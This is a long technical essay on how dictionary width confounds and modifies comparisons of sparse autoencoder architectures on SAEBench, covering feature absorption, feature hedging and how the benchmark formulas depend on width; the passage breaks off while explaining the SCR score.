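# Dictionary width as a confound in sparse autoencoder benchmark comparisons

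## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary width and what a fair comparison requires

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study the inside of a larger one, usually a language model. While a language model reads a token (a word or part of a word), each of its layers holds a long list of numbers called the activation vector. An SAE rewrites that vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text or words that begin with S. The designer chooses the number of entries, called the dictionary width, and this choice affects an SAE's scores on standard benchmarks whatever the rest of the design. When a new kind of SAE beats an old one in a published comparison, some or all of its advantage may therefore depend on the width at which they were tested.

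Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for those features have to overlap. An SAE tries to find these directions, so it needs more dictionary entries than the activation vector has numbers. It can still describe each input with only a few of them. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, explains that all the text on the internet may span a great many concepts, while a single sentence contains very few.

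### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$, with $n$ numbers, into a list of $M$ numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ removes negative values and, in most designs, small positive ones too. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the language model's activation space, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the active entries, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant. In the basic design, training minimises

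$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the activity in $f(x)$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for fewer active entries. Without any pressure towards sparsity, a wide autoencoder could copy its input perfectly without helping anyone understand it.

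A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its activation value and its decoder direction. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses this word to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the "features" that the language model is supposed to contain, since the two may not coincide. The width, $M$, is the number of latents. Papers abbreviate widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 as 4k, 16k and 65k.

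Some papers give the expansion factor instead, which is the width divided by $n$. Dictionaries of equal width can have quite different expansion factors when their language models differ in dimension. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen language models, includes a dictionary of about 65,000 latents on a model with 4,096 dimensions, which gives a factor of 16. The same dictionary width on Pythia-160M, a small research model with 768 dimensions, would give a factor of about 85.

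L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. An L0 of 40 is about 1% of the latents in a 4k dictionary but 0.06% of those in a 65k one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows SAE latents through a language model's training, treats raw L0 as not comparable across widths and also reports the active share of the dictionary. A comparison between SAEs of different widths can hold either L0 or the active share equal, but not both. If the SAEs have the same width, equal L0 also means equal active share.

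### The main architectures

An SAE's architecture is its activation rule and training loss, as distinct from its width and L0. Seven architectures recur in the benchmark literature.

The original ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the activations, which also makes active latents fire too weakly. The Gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and penalises only the first computation. TopK drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest values on each token, so the designer sets L0 directly. BatchTopK selects the largest values across a batch of tokens instead, which lets a token with more content use more latents. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which it stays at zero, and penalises the number of active latents. P-anneal keeps the ReLU rule but changes the shape of the penalty during training, from the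 sum of the activations towards a count of the active ones. A Matryoshka SAE uses BatchTopK selection and also trains nested prefixes of its dictionary (say the first thousand latents, then the first four thousand) to rebuild the input on their own. This pushes general concepts into the earliest latents.

The choice among these depends partly on taste and partly on evidence, which can be hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues note that published comparisons of Gated and TopK SAEs differ in whether they match width, how they measure accuracy and how they treat inactive latents, and that which of the two ranks higher depends on the protocol.

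### SAEBench

Nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model to check a dictionary against. For several years, researchers mostly compared SAEs by reconstruction accuracy at a given L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAEBench* that this is not enough, because an SAE of infinite width could have one latent for every possible input and reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, yet offer no insight into the model. They built SAEBench, a public suite of eight evaluations, to cover more of what users want from an SAE.

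| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss Recovered | How well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation |
| Automated Interpretability | How well a language model can predict, from a short description of a latent, which texts will activate it |
| k-sparse probing | How well a classifier that sees only the k most relevant latents detects a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language |
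| Feature Absorption | How much of a simple concept, the first letter of a word, has moved out of its main latents and into more specific ones |
| Unlearning | How far forcing selected latents to negative values removes knowledge of dangerous biology while sparing other knowledge |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | How far switching off a few latents frees a biased classifier from an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions |
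| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | How far switching off the latents for one class harms that class's classifier and leaves the others alone |
| RAVEL | How cleanly a change to some latents alters one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering another, such as the language people speak there |

SCR and TPP switch off a fixed number of latents (20 in the headline results), and the headline probing results use a single latent. Width can therefore affect a score through the scoring rule as well as through what the SAE has learned.

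Karvonen and colleagues also released SAEs to run the tests on. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the suite, reports 252 of them, one for each combination of seven architectures, three widths (4k, 16k and 65k), six levels of L0 and two language models (Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M). Every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, with the same data in the same order, so researchers can compare all seven architectures at any one of the three widths with little else changing.

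People use the suite to measure progress in SAE design, tune training settings and choose an SAE for a particular job. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that people testing a new method train several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 and evaluate them against directly comparable baselines. Many scores change with sparsity, so results at a single L0 could mislead. In their guide, they do not recommend a similar sweep over width, although much the same reasoning would support one.

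### Confounding and effect modification

Dictionary width can spoil a comparison in two separate ways, and epidemiologists have established names for both. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, introduce confounding with an imaginary finding that people without gum disease own more bookshelves. The association recurs every year in large samples, but owning bookshelves doesn't protect anyone's gums. Socioeconomic position confounds the comparison, because richer and better educated people tend to own more books and also to see a dentist regularly.

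Dictionary width can confound a comparison of SAE architectures because it can also affect the benchmark score. If a group trains its new SAE at a width of 16k and compares it with a published baseline at 65k, the two differ in both architecture and width, and you can't tell from the scores alone which difference produced the gap.

Width fits the more exact definition of a confounder that Bashir and colleagues give in a note, which is based on the variables an analyst has to adjust for. It does not fit the definition they use for teaching, a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, because width does not cause anyone to choose an architecture. Width and architecture are usually linked by convenience, since research groups have their own training habits and released baselines exist at only some widths.

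*Shaped SAEs* (2026) shows how the limited availability of baselines creates a risk of comparing SAEs of different widths. The paper tests a new SAE design with 16K and 32K dictionaries, but its Matryoshka baseline exists only at 32K, and SAEBench has no SAEs at that width. The paper avoids the confound by comparing its design with Matryoshka only at 32K. This is the right decision, but it limits the comparison to one width.

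The second problem is testing at only one width. If every SAE in a test has 65,536 latents, the comparison is fair for dictionaries of that width, but the result may not hold at 16k. If it doesn't, width is an effect modifier, meaning that it changes how much difference the architecture makes. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the example of an exposure that multiplies the rate of a disease by 3.0 in men and by 1.5 in women, where both figures are correct. The guidance calls effect modification "entirely different from confounding", and it needs a different remedy, because matching widths removes the confound but doesn't show whether the result would hold at another width.

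The scores below are invented. They show both problems for two imaginary architectures, A and B, on a test where higher is better.

| Invented scores | 16k | 65k | Change from 16k to 65k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Architecture B | 0.34 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| A minus B | −0.04 | +0.04 | |

A group that tests A at 16k against B at 65k finds A ahead, 0.30 to 0.24. A is actually 0.04 behind B when both are at 16k, but B loses 0.10 by being wider, which gives A its lead of 0.06. A second group that tests A at 65k against B at 16k finds B ahead by 0.06. Both gaps are larger than the true difference between the architectures at either width.

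With widths matched, B wins by 0.04 at 16k and A wins by 0.04 at 65k. Both results are correct, so the ranking depends on width. Averaging over the two widths hides this, because each architecture averages 0.29 and they appear tied when they are not tied at either width. *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* warns that a single overall estimate distorts the picture when effect modification is present, and recommends a separate estimate for each level of the third variable, although this reduces statistical power. For SAEs, separate estimates also take more compute, since every added width requires another set of training runs for each architecture and each L0.

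In the extreme case, changing the dictionary width reverses which autoencoder scores higher, but it may also just shrink or grow the lead. Whether the lead has changed at all can then depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If two autoencoders score 0.20 and 0.10 at one width and 0.40 and 0.30 at another, the difference stays at 0.10 but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.33. A reversal shows up on either measure, so it is the clearest change to look for.

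A variable can both confound a comparison and modify the effect being measured, as width does in the invented table. *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* describes a cohort in which smokers have four times the heart disease of non-smokers. When people are grouped by diet, the ratio is 1.03 in one group and 1.86 in the other. Diet had inflated the crude ratio, and the effect of smoking also differs between the two diets.

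Matching widths is also difficult in practice because some latents, called dead latents, never fire, so a dictionary can use fewer latents than its stated width. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the share of latents that fire in SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of about 20. For TopK SAEs, the share is 99.8% at a width of 4k, 98.6% at 16k and 90.3% at 65k. For JumpReLU SAEs, it is 62.2%, 40.9% and 22.0% at the same widths. The 65k JumpReLU dictionary therefore has about 14,400 live latents, fewer than the roughly 16,200 in the 16k TopK dictionary.

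Matching live latents instead of stated width is probably a mistake for someone choosing an architecture. The designer sets the stated width, but the number of live latents is partly a result of the architecture and its training recipe. It is what Bashir and colleagues call a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to outcome, so holding it fixed would remove part of the effect under study. Matching the live count is better for a researcher who wants to know what an activation rule does with a given number of working latents.

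### Why no single width can serve as the standard

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) describes SAEBench as the de facto standard and says the field advances through small comparisons, with later work building on whichever variant scored best. An error in one comparison can therefore carry over into later designs.

Large releases also depend on such evidence. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models. The team trained them all with a version of the Matryoshka loss because earlier work had found that it reduces feature absorption. The announcement suggests a width of 262k for most users, and some of the dictionaries have about a million latents. The widest Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench have 65k. In a March 2025 update to the blog post that accompanies the suite, Karvonen and colleagues add that Matryoshka's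 advantages are most apparent at that width and may shrink or vanish at smaller ones. Google DeepMind made a good choice if this trend continues at larger widths, but going from 65k to 262k means extrapolating in width, the variable on which the advantage seems to depend.

If we knew how many features a language model has, that number would give us a natural width at which to compare SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes the true number to be unknown and probably very large. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark that uses artificial activations instead of a language model. It deliberately recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than its number of known features, because it takes SAEs for language models to be always narrower than the true number of features. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which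 roughly 12 million are live, but point out that such numbers describe the fitted dictionary and do not count the model's features.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that training ever larger SAEs will lead to one correct set of units. In their illustration, a small dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes uses two latents to describe a blue square, while a larger dictionary with a latent for every pair of colour and shape uses only one. The larger dictionary gives a sparser description and the smaller one has more basic parts, so the better choice depends on the purpose. Leask et al. call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise users to try several widths on their task. Someone who already knows which width they will use can reasonably compare architectures at that width alone, but claiming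 that one architecture is better without specifying a width requires matched comparisons at several widths.

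## Why a larger dictionary learns different features: theory and toy models

An extra latent can lower an SAE's training loss in two ways. It can represent something the dictionary previously missed, which reduces the reconstruction error. It can also take the place of two older latents when both would be active, like the blue-square latent in Leask and colleagues' example, which only makes the representation sparser. In the second case the dictionary covers nothing new, but some older latents may now respond to different inputs. Such changes cause much of the effect of width on benchmark scores.

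### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several specific latents in a wide SAE replace one general latent in a narrower SAE. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, credit the first description to Bricken and colleagues (2023), who trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model. With 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three responded to it: one mostly to the letters, one mostly to the digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

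In the absorption study, Chanin and colleagues found that a 16k SAE for Gemma-2-2B had one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". A classifier that uses both latents detects the letter better than one that uses a single latent, by about 0.08 in F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Both latents come from the same SAE, so the example shows a concept that is already split. The paper's glossary describes a narrower SAE with one latent for both cases, but only as an illustration. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because the two latents are easy to find and some users may prefer them separate.

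### Feature absorption in a model with four features

Absorption does more harm because the general latent still appears to represent the same feature but no longer fires on some of its cases. To show how this happens, Chanin and colleagues built artificial data from four known features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature, which later becomes the parent, was present in 25% of inputs, and each of the other three in 5%. Each feature present added a vector of length 1 to the input. They trained a ReLU SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs.

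When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. Chanin and colleagues then made the second feature a child of the first: it still occurred in 5% of inputs, but only when the parent was also present. "Short" and "starts with S" are related in this way, since every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S. The SAE now learned this:

| | When the encoder makes it fire | Direction the decoder adds |
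|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | Parent present, child absent | Parent |
| Child latent | Child present | Parent + child |

The two latents for the independent features remained correct.

The reason is a small saving in sparsity. The child and parent occur together in 5% of inputs, and the parent occurs alone in 20%. If each has its own latent, the expected number of active latents for the pair is

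$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.30$$

After absorption, one latent is enough in either case:

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.25$$

Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them, and absorption has the lower penalty.

Training can also reach full absorption gradually. In their proof, Chanin and colleagues vary $\delta$ from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). As $\delta$ grows, the child latent takes on more of the parent's direction, and the parent latent fires more weakly when the child is present. The total activation is $0.05(2-\delta) + 0.20$, which falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25, so there is no barrier to gradient descent along this path. The proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow longer as it takes on the parent. Many SAEs fix decoder directions at length 1, so the child latent must fire at $\sqrt{2}$, or about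 1.41, to add both features. The total activation at full absorption is then about 0.27, which is higher than 0.25 but still below the 0.30 without absorption.

The user loses recall, the share of a concept's cases on which its latent fires. The parent latent now fires on 20% of inputs when it should fire on 25%, so its recall is 80%. The experiment had only one child, but the same arithmetic applies to a parent with several. Suppose that each child occurs in 5% of inputs, no two occur together, and each has its own latent.

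| Absorbed children | Expected active latents if separate | Expected active latents after absorption | Recall of the parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the published setup) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 3 (extension) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 5 (extension) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0% |

With three children, the parent latent fails to fire on most of the parent's occurrences. With five, the children account for every occurrence, so the parent latent never fires and the concept has split completely.

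A child feature can absorb part of its parent only if the child has its own latent. A dictionary with no latent for "short" has to use its "starts with S" latent on that word or misrepresent the word's first letter. A wider dictionary has room for more children, so the parent's latent can fail to fire on more of the cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows this in SAEs for a small language model trained on children's stories. In a 300-latent SAE, one latent fires on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". The closest match in a 1,000-latent SAE does not fire on "Lily", which has its own latent.

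Chanin and colleagues found a real case with the word "short" in another SAE for Gemma-2-2B. A "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short", while a latent for that word does fire. The "short" latent's decoder direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the general latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the language model's preference for S as the first letter. This effect was no longer significant when they first removed the S component from the latent, which shows that the language model was getting the first letter from that component of the "short" latent.

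Absorption also occurs under less simple conditions than those of the first experiment. When the strength of the parent feature varied, its latent sometimes still fired alongside the child's, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 with the child present. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption without an explicit sparsity penalty, in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features. When one latent doesn't have to fire, another can fire in its place and improve the reconstruction. Most SAEBench architectures should therefore be under the same pressure, though perhaps not equally.

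### What an optimal dictionary looks like as it grows

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the more general result that an optimal dictionary cannot contain an unaltered parent and child. The condition concerns the angle $\theta$ between the decoder directions of two latents. The second latent's activation is shifted to have mean zero, then rescaled so that "off" becomes −1. At an optimum, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range that this rescaled activation covers while the first latent is off.

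Suppose the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. This forces $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must have the same direction. Distinct latents for "dog" and "labrador" therefore can't both stay as they are. Splitting removes the conflict by giving each breed its own latent, while absorption does so by turning "dog" into "a dog of none of the listed breeds". This is why Dorrell treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category.

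Under the same theory, an optimal dictionary can keep splitting latents until every data point has its own. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing straight at that input could reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. Fewer latents are enough if many points lie on the same ray from the decoder's constant offset, because those points can share one. Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents became active, one for each arm. Language model activations presumably lie on far more rays, so splitting is unlikely to end at any width in current use.

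Dorrell also checked the angle condition on an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. None of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs violated it on French text and on code, so the test can fail. Meeting the condition is necessary for an optimum but doesn't guarantee one, and the theory leaves out the restrictions that particular encoders impose.

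Even an SAE with unlimited width cannot separate every concept. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that activate several latents at once form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that such a group of latents can pick out a concept exactly only if the smallest convex region around the concept contains no other data. Suppose the activations for labradors lie in the middle of those for dogs. Any convex region that includes all the surrounding dogs must also include the labradors, so no number of jointly active latents can represent "dog but not labrador" exactly. The theorem limits what an SAE can represent, and a trained SAE may do worse.

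### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Wide dictionaries absorb features, but narrow ones have an opposite problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents for two correlated features, it mixes some of one into the latent for the other.

Their simplest experiment trained an SAE with one latent on data with two features. When the features were independent, the latent learned only the more common one. They then used a parent and child feature with the same frequencies as in the absorption experiment. The parent appeared in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent. The latent learned mostly the parent, with about a quarter as much of the child mixed in.

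Squared error explains the mixture. Consider a latent with the same encoder and decoder direction, no offsets, and an angle $\varphi$ from the parent towards the child. Its expected reconstruction error is

$$0.20\,\sin^2\varphi + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi)$$

The first term is the error on inputs that contain only the parent, and the second is the error on inputs that contain both. A pure parent latent, with $\varphi = 0$, has a total error of 0.050. The error is lowest at about 13 degrees, where it is 0.038 and the latent contains 0.24 times as much child as parent, close to what the trained SAE learned. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often.

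Hedging can also occur without a strict hierarchy between features. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. If they tend to occur together, mixing depends on the penalty coefficient, and it occurred at 0.001 but not at 0.1.

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure towards sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
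| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for only some of the features |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder misses some cases | Encoder and decoder both mix in another feature |
| Worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

To look for hedging in SAEs for language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus the movement expected along random directions. When they added only one latent to an 8,192-latent SAE, the new latent came to represent CSS, the code that styles web pages. The old latent that moved most along the new latent's direction was for an HTML attribute mainly used to link CSS files, and it had apparently also represented part of the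 CSS concept. With 64 added latents, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at 65,536.

So an ordinary SAE probably has at least one of these problems at any width. Of the two, SAEBench directly scores only absorption, which gives narrow dictionaries an advantage on that score even if their latents mix features.

### Where the extra latents go

The absorption experiment shows what happens once a child has a latent, but it takes the latent for granted. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model how an SAE with $N$ latents should distribute them among features. Feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it has $n_i$ latents. The best distribution minimises

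$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, each feature needs only one latent, so the $N$ latents represent the $N$ most common features. Doubling the width doubles the number of features found, and the new ones are rarer than all the old ones.

Some features may be manifolds, meaning they have more than one dimension. The values of such a feature could form a circle, for example. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly, with each latent firing on a shorter arc. They call this tiling. An SAE can use dozens of latents on one circle before the loss levels off.

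An extra latent should go wherever it reduces the total loss most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manifold feature occurs on 10% of tokens and its loss per occurrence is $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. Going from 100 latents to 101 reduces the total loss by about 0.00005. If a first latent would remove a loss of 1 per occurrence on a simple feature, that feature has to occur on more than about one token in 20,000 to reduce the total loss by more. If it is rarer than that, the extra latent should go to the manifold.

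Michaud and colleagues summarise the competition with two exponents. Feature frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the loss on each manifold falls quickly enough for the number of discovered features to grow in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the number of features grows only as

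$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for instance, going from 4k to 65k latents multiplies the width by 16 but the number of features learned by only about 9. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features learned. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$ and all the others were simple, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

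Nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for the features of a language model, so it is unknown whether this happens in real SAEs. Michaud and colleagues also found that when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, their SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents early and did not tile, which is a reason for optimism. The model assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that absorption doesn't occur, so it can't predict how tiling and absorption combine. It does suggest one way width could affect architectures differently. If the loss curves $L_i$ depend on the activation rule, two SAEs with equal widths but different activation rules could divide their latents differently between new features and finer tiles.

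### Why Matryoshka SAEs might scale differently

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to keep general latents intact as the dictionary grows. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the nested prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of prefix sizes. The last term is a standard auxiliary loss, and its weight $\alpha$ is unrelated to the exponent in the allocation model.

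The four-feature example shows why this should help. If the first prefix contains the parent latent but not the child latent, and the parent stops firing when the child is present, that prefix reconstructs neither feature on those inputs, and its squared error there rises from 1 to 2. Those inputs make up 5% of the data, so the expected error rises by 0.05 for every prefix that contains the parent but not the child. Absorption would still reduce the average number of active latents by 0.05, but the penalty on each was only 0.00003 in the original experiment, so the saving is tiny by comparison. A BatchTopK version has no such penalty, so the benefit of absorption depends on how much another latent could improve the reconstruction in the freed place.

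This protection shouldn't weaken as the dictionary grows, if the early prefixes stay the same size. In an ordinary SAE, every new child latent can fire in place of its parent on some inputs. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first prefix has to reconstruct the input without the later latents, however many there are. The gap in absorption between the two designs should therefore widen with dictionary width.

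However, this protection works only when a prefix boundary lies between parent and child. The 65k Matryoshka SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained has prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. More than half of its latents are only in the last prefix, and absorption can occur between a parent and child in this group as it would in an ordinary SAE.

In a test on artificial data, Bussmann and colleagues arranged 20 features in a tree, so that each child feature occurred only with its parent. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same width recovered the features almost exactly. The comparison is fair, but because it uses only one width, it supports the mechanism without testing the prediction about scaling. The benchmark results at several widths test that prediction better.

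Matryoshka SAEs are prone to hedging because their inner prefixes are in effect very narrow dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues demonstrate the trade-off between hedging and absorption with one parent feature and three child features. Giving the inner prefix too much weight in the loss mixed the child features into the parent latent, while removing the prefix brought absorption back. At a weight of 0.25, the two errors roughly cancelled and the SAE was nearly perfect. A single weight per prefix can't always balance the two errors for every feature at once.

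Together, these mechanisms suggest that a Matryoshka SAE's lead depends on width. Absorption increases with width, so a small dictionary has less of it to prevent, while the nested prefixes still cause hedging. A ranking reversal between 4k and 65k would be consistent with the theory, though the theory doesn't determine the size of either effect.

### Trained SAEs may not reach the optimum

Most of this reasoning starts from the solution with the lowest loss, or from small experiments that came close to it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested a harder case, with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. The experiments varied the sparsity penalty, the dictionary width and the share of features arranged in parent-child pairs. Each SAE could either recover the features or merge a pair into one latent, as the child latent does in absorption.

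In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered the full set and none contained a merged latent. The inputs contained four to eight features on average, but the 256-latent SAEs used roughly 75 to 120 latents to describe them. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, while a match required 0.95. Plascencia calls this outcome diffuse. Doubling the training time in one setting barely changed it. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method, at widths of 128, 256 and 512, also produced no recoveries or merges.

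Width still mattered. With the other variables held at one setting, increasing the number of latents from 256 to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Feature splitting also appeared in five of the 20 runs at 512 latents and in none of the main runs at 256. The extra latents brought the dictionary closer to the true features, which you wouldn't expect from any of the arguments about absorption.

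These results show that trained SAEs may not behave as the optimum predicts, but they don't refute the absorption mechanism. The SAEs used the basic ReLU design, and 23% to 48% of their latents were active on each input, while SAEs for language models usually have a few per cent active at most. The test of hierarchy was also weak. Making a feature a child reduced its frequency to about one input in 1,000, so absorbing it would reduce the number of active latents per input by only 0.001, compared with 0.05 in the four-feature experiment. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, so the evidence that it exists doesn't depend on a theory of optimal dictionaries. Finding out how fast absorption grows with width, and whether it grows equally in every architecture, requires training SAEs at different widths and measuring it.

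## How benchmark formulas respond to the number of latents

SAEBench's scores depend on dictionary width in different ways. Some are based on the best latent in the whole dictionary, while others are based on the effect of switching off the same number of latents in every dictionary. Two SAEs of different widths can therefore get different scores even if they capture a concept equally well.

### k-sparse probing

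In SAEBench, this score covers 35 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a biography describes a professor. Karvonen and colleagues first average each latent's activation over the tokens of a text $t$, which gives $\bar a_j(t)$ for latent $j$. They then compute how much higher this average is on texts where the answer is yes:

$$\Delta_j = \operatorname{mean}_{t\,\in\,\text{yes}} \bar a_j(t) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{t\,\in\,\text{no}} \bar a_j(t)$$

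They keep the $k$ latents with the largest difference, train a classifier on them using 4,000 texts, and report its accuracy on 1,000 others. They run the test with $k$ equal to 1, 2 and 5.

A 65k dictionary has 16 times as many candidate latents as a 4k one, so it may contain a closer match to the concept. Chance matches add little, because if the differences were normally distributed noise, the largest of 65,536 would be less than a fifth bigger than the largest of 4,096. However, splitting and absorption spread the concept over more latents while $k$ stays the same, so the $k$ chosen latents may capture less of it. Which effect is stronger depends on the concept, so the formula doesn't determine whether a wider dictionary scores higher or lower.

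The loss from spreading is easiest to see in F1. Suppose a latent never fires on a wrong case, so its precision is perfect, and its recall is $r$. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

In the earlier arithmetic, the parent latent has a recall of 80% with one absorbed child and 40% with three. Since it never fires wrongly, its F1 is 0.89 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. If a wider dictionary adds latents for two more children, the parent latent therefore loses 0.32 in F1. A classifier with $k = 5$ could use the parent latent and all three child latents to reach an F1 of 1.

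SAEBench reports accuracy for this test, and accuracy falls by less. If 20% of the texts are yes cases, the lowest share Karvonen and colleagues aimed for, the same loss of recall lowers accuracy from 0.96 to 0.88. Averaging over a whole text reduces the loss further, because a latent that misses one relevant word may fire on another. If each text has five relevant words and the latent has an independent 40% chance of firing on each, it fires at least once in 92% of the texts.

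The selection rule can also pick the wrong latent. A latent that fires on 80% of the yes texts with an average strength of 2 has a difference of 1.6, while one that fires on 40% of them with a strength of 5 has a difference of 2.0. The rule keeps the second, although the first is the better detector. Wide dictionaries contain more narrow latents, and some of these fire strongly, as the latent for "short" did. Karvonen and colleagues chose this rule because earlier work had found it about as good as more complex ones, so such mistakes may be uncommon.

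### Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation

One of the SCR tests starts with a set of biographies that contains only male professors and female nurses. A classifier trained to tell the two professions apart on this set also learns to use gender. Karvonen and colleagues rank the SAE's latents by how much they contribute to a separate gender classifier, set the top 20 to zero, and measure how well the biased classifier now identifies professions in a balanced set. The score is

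$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after the change, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. With invented accuracies of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.95, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33.

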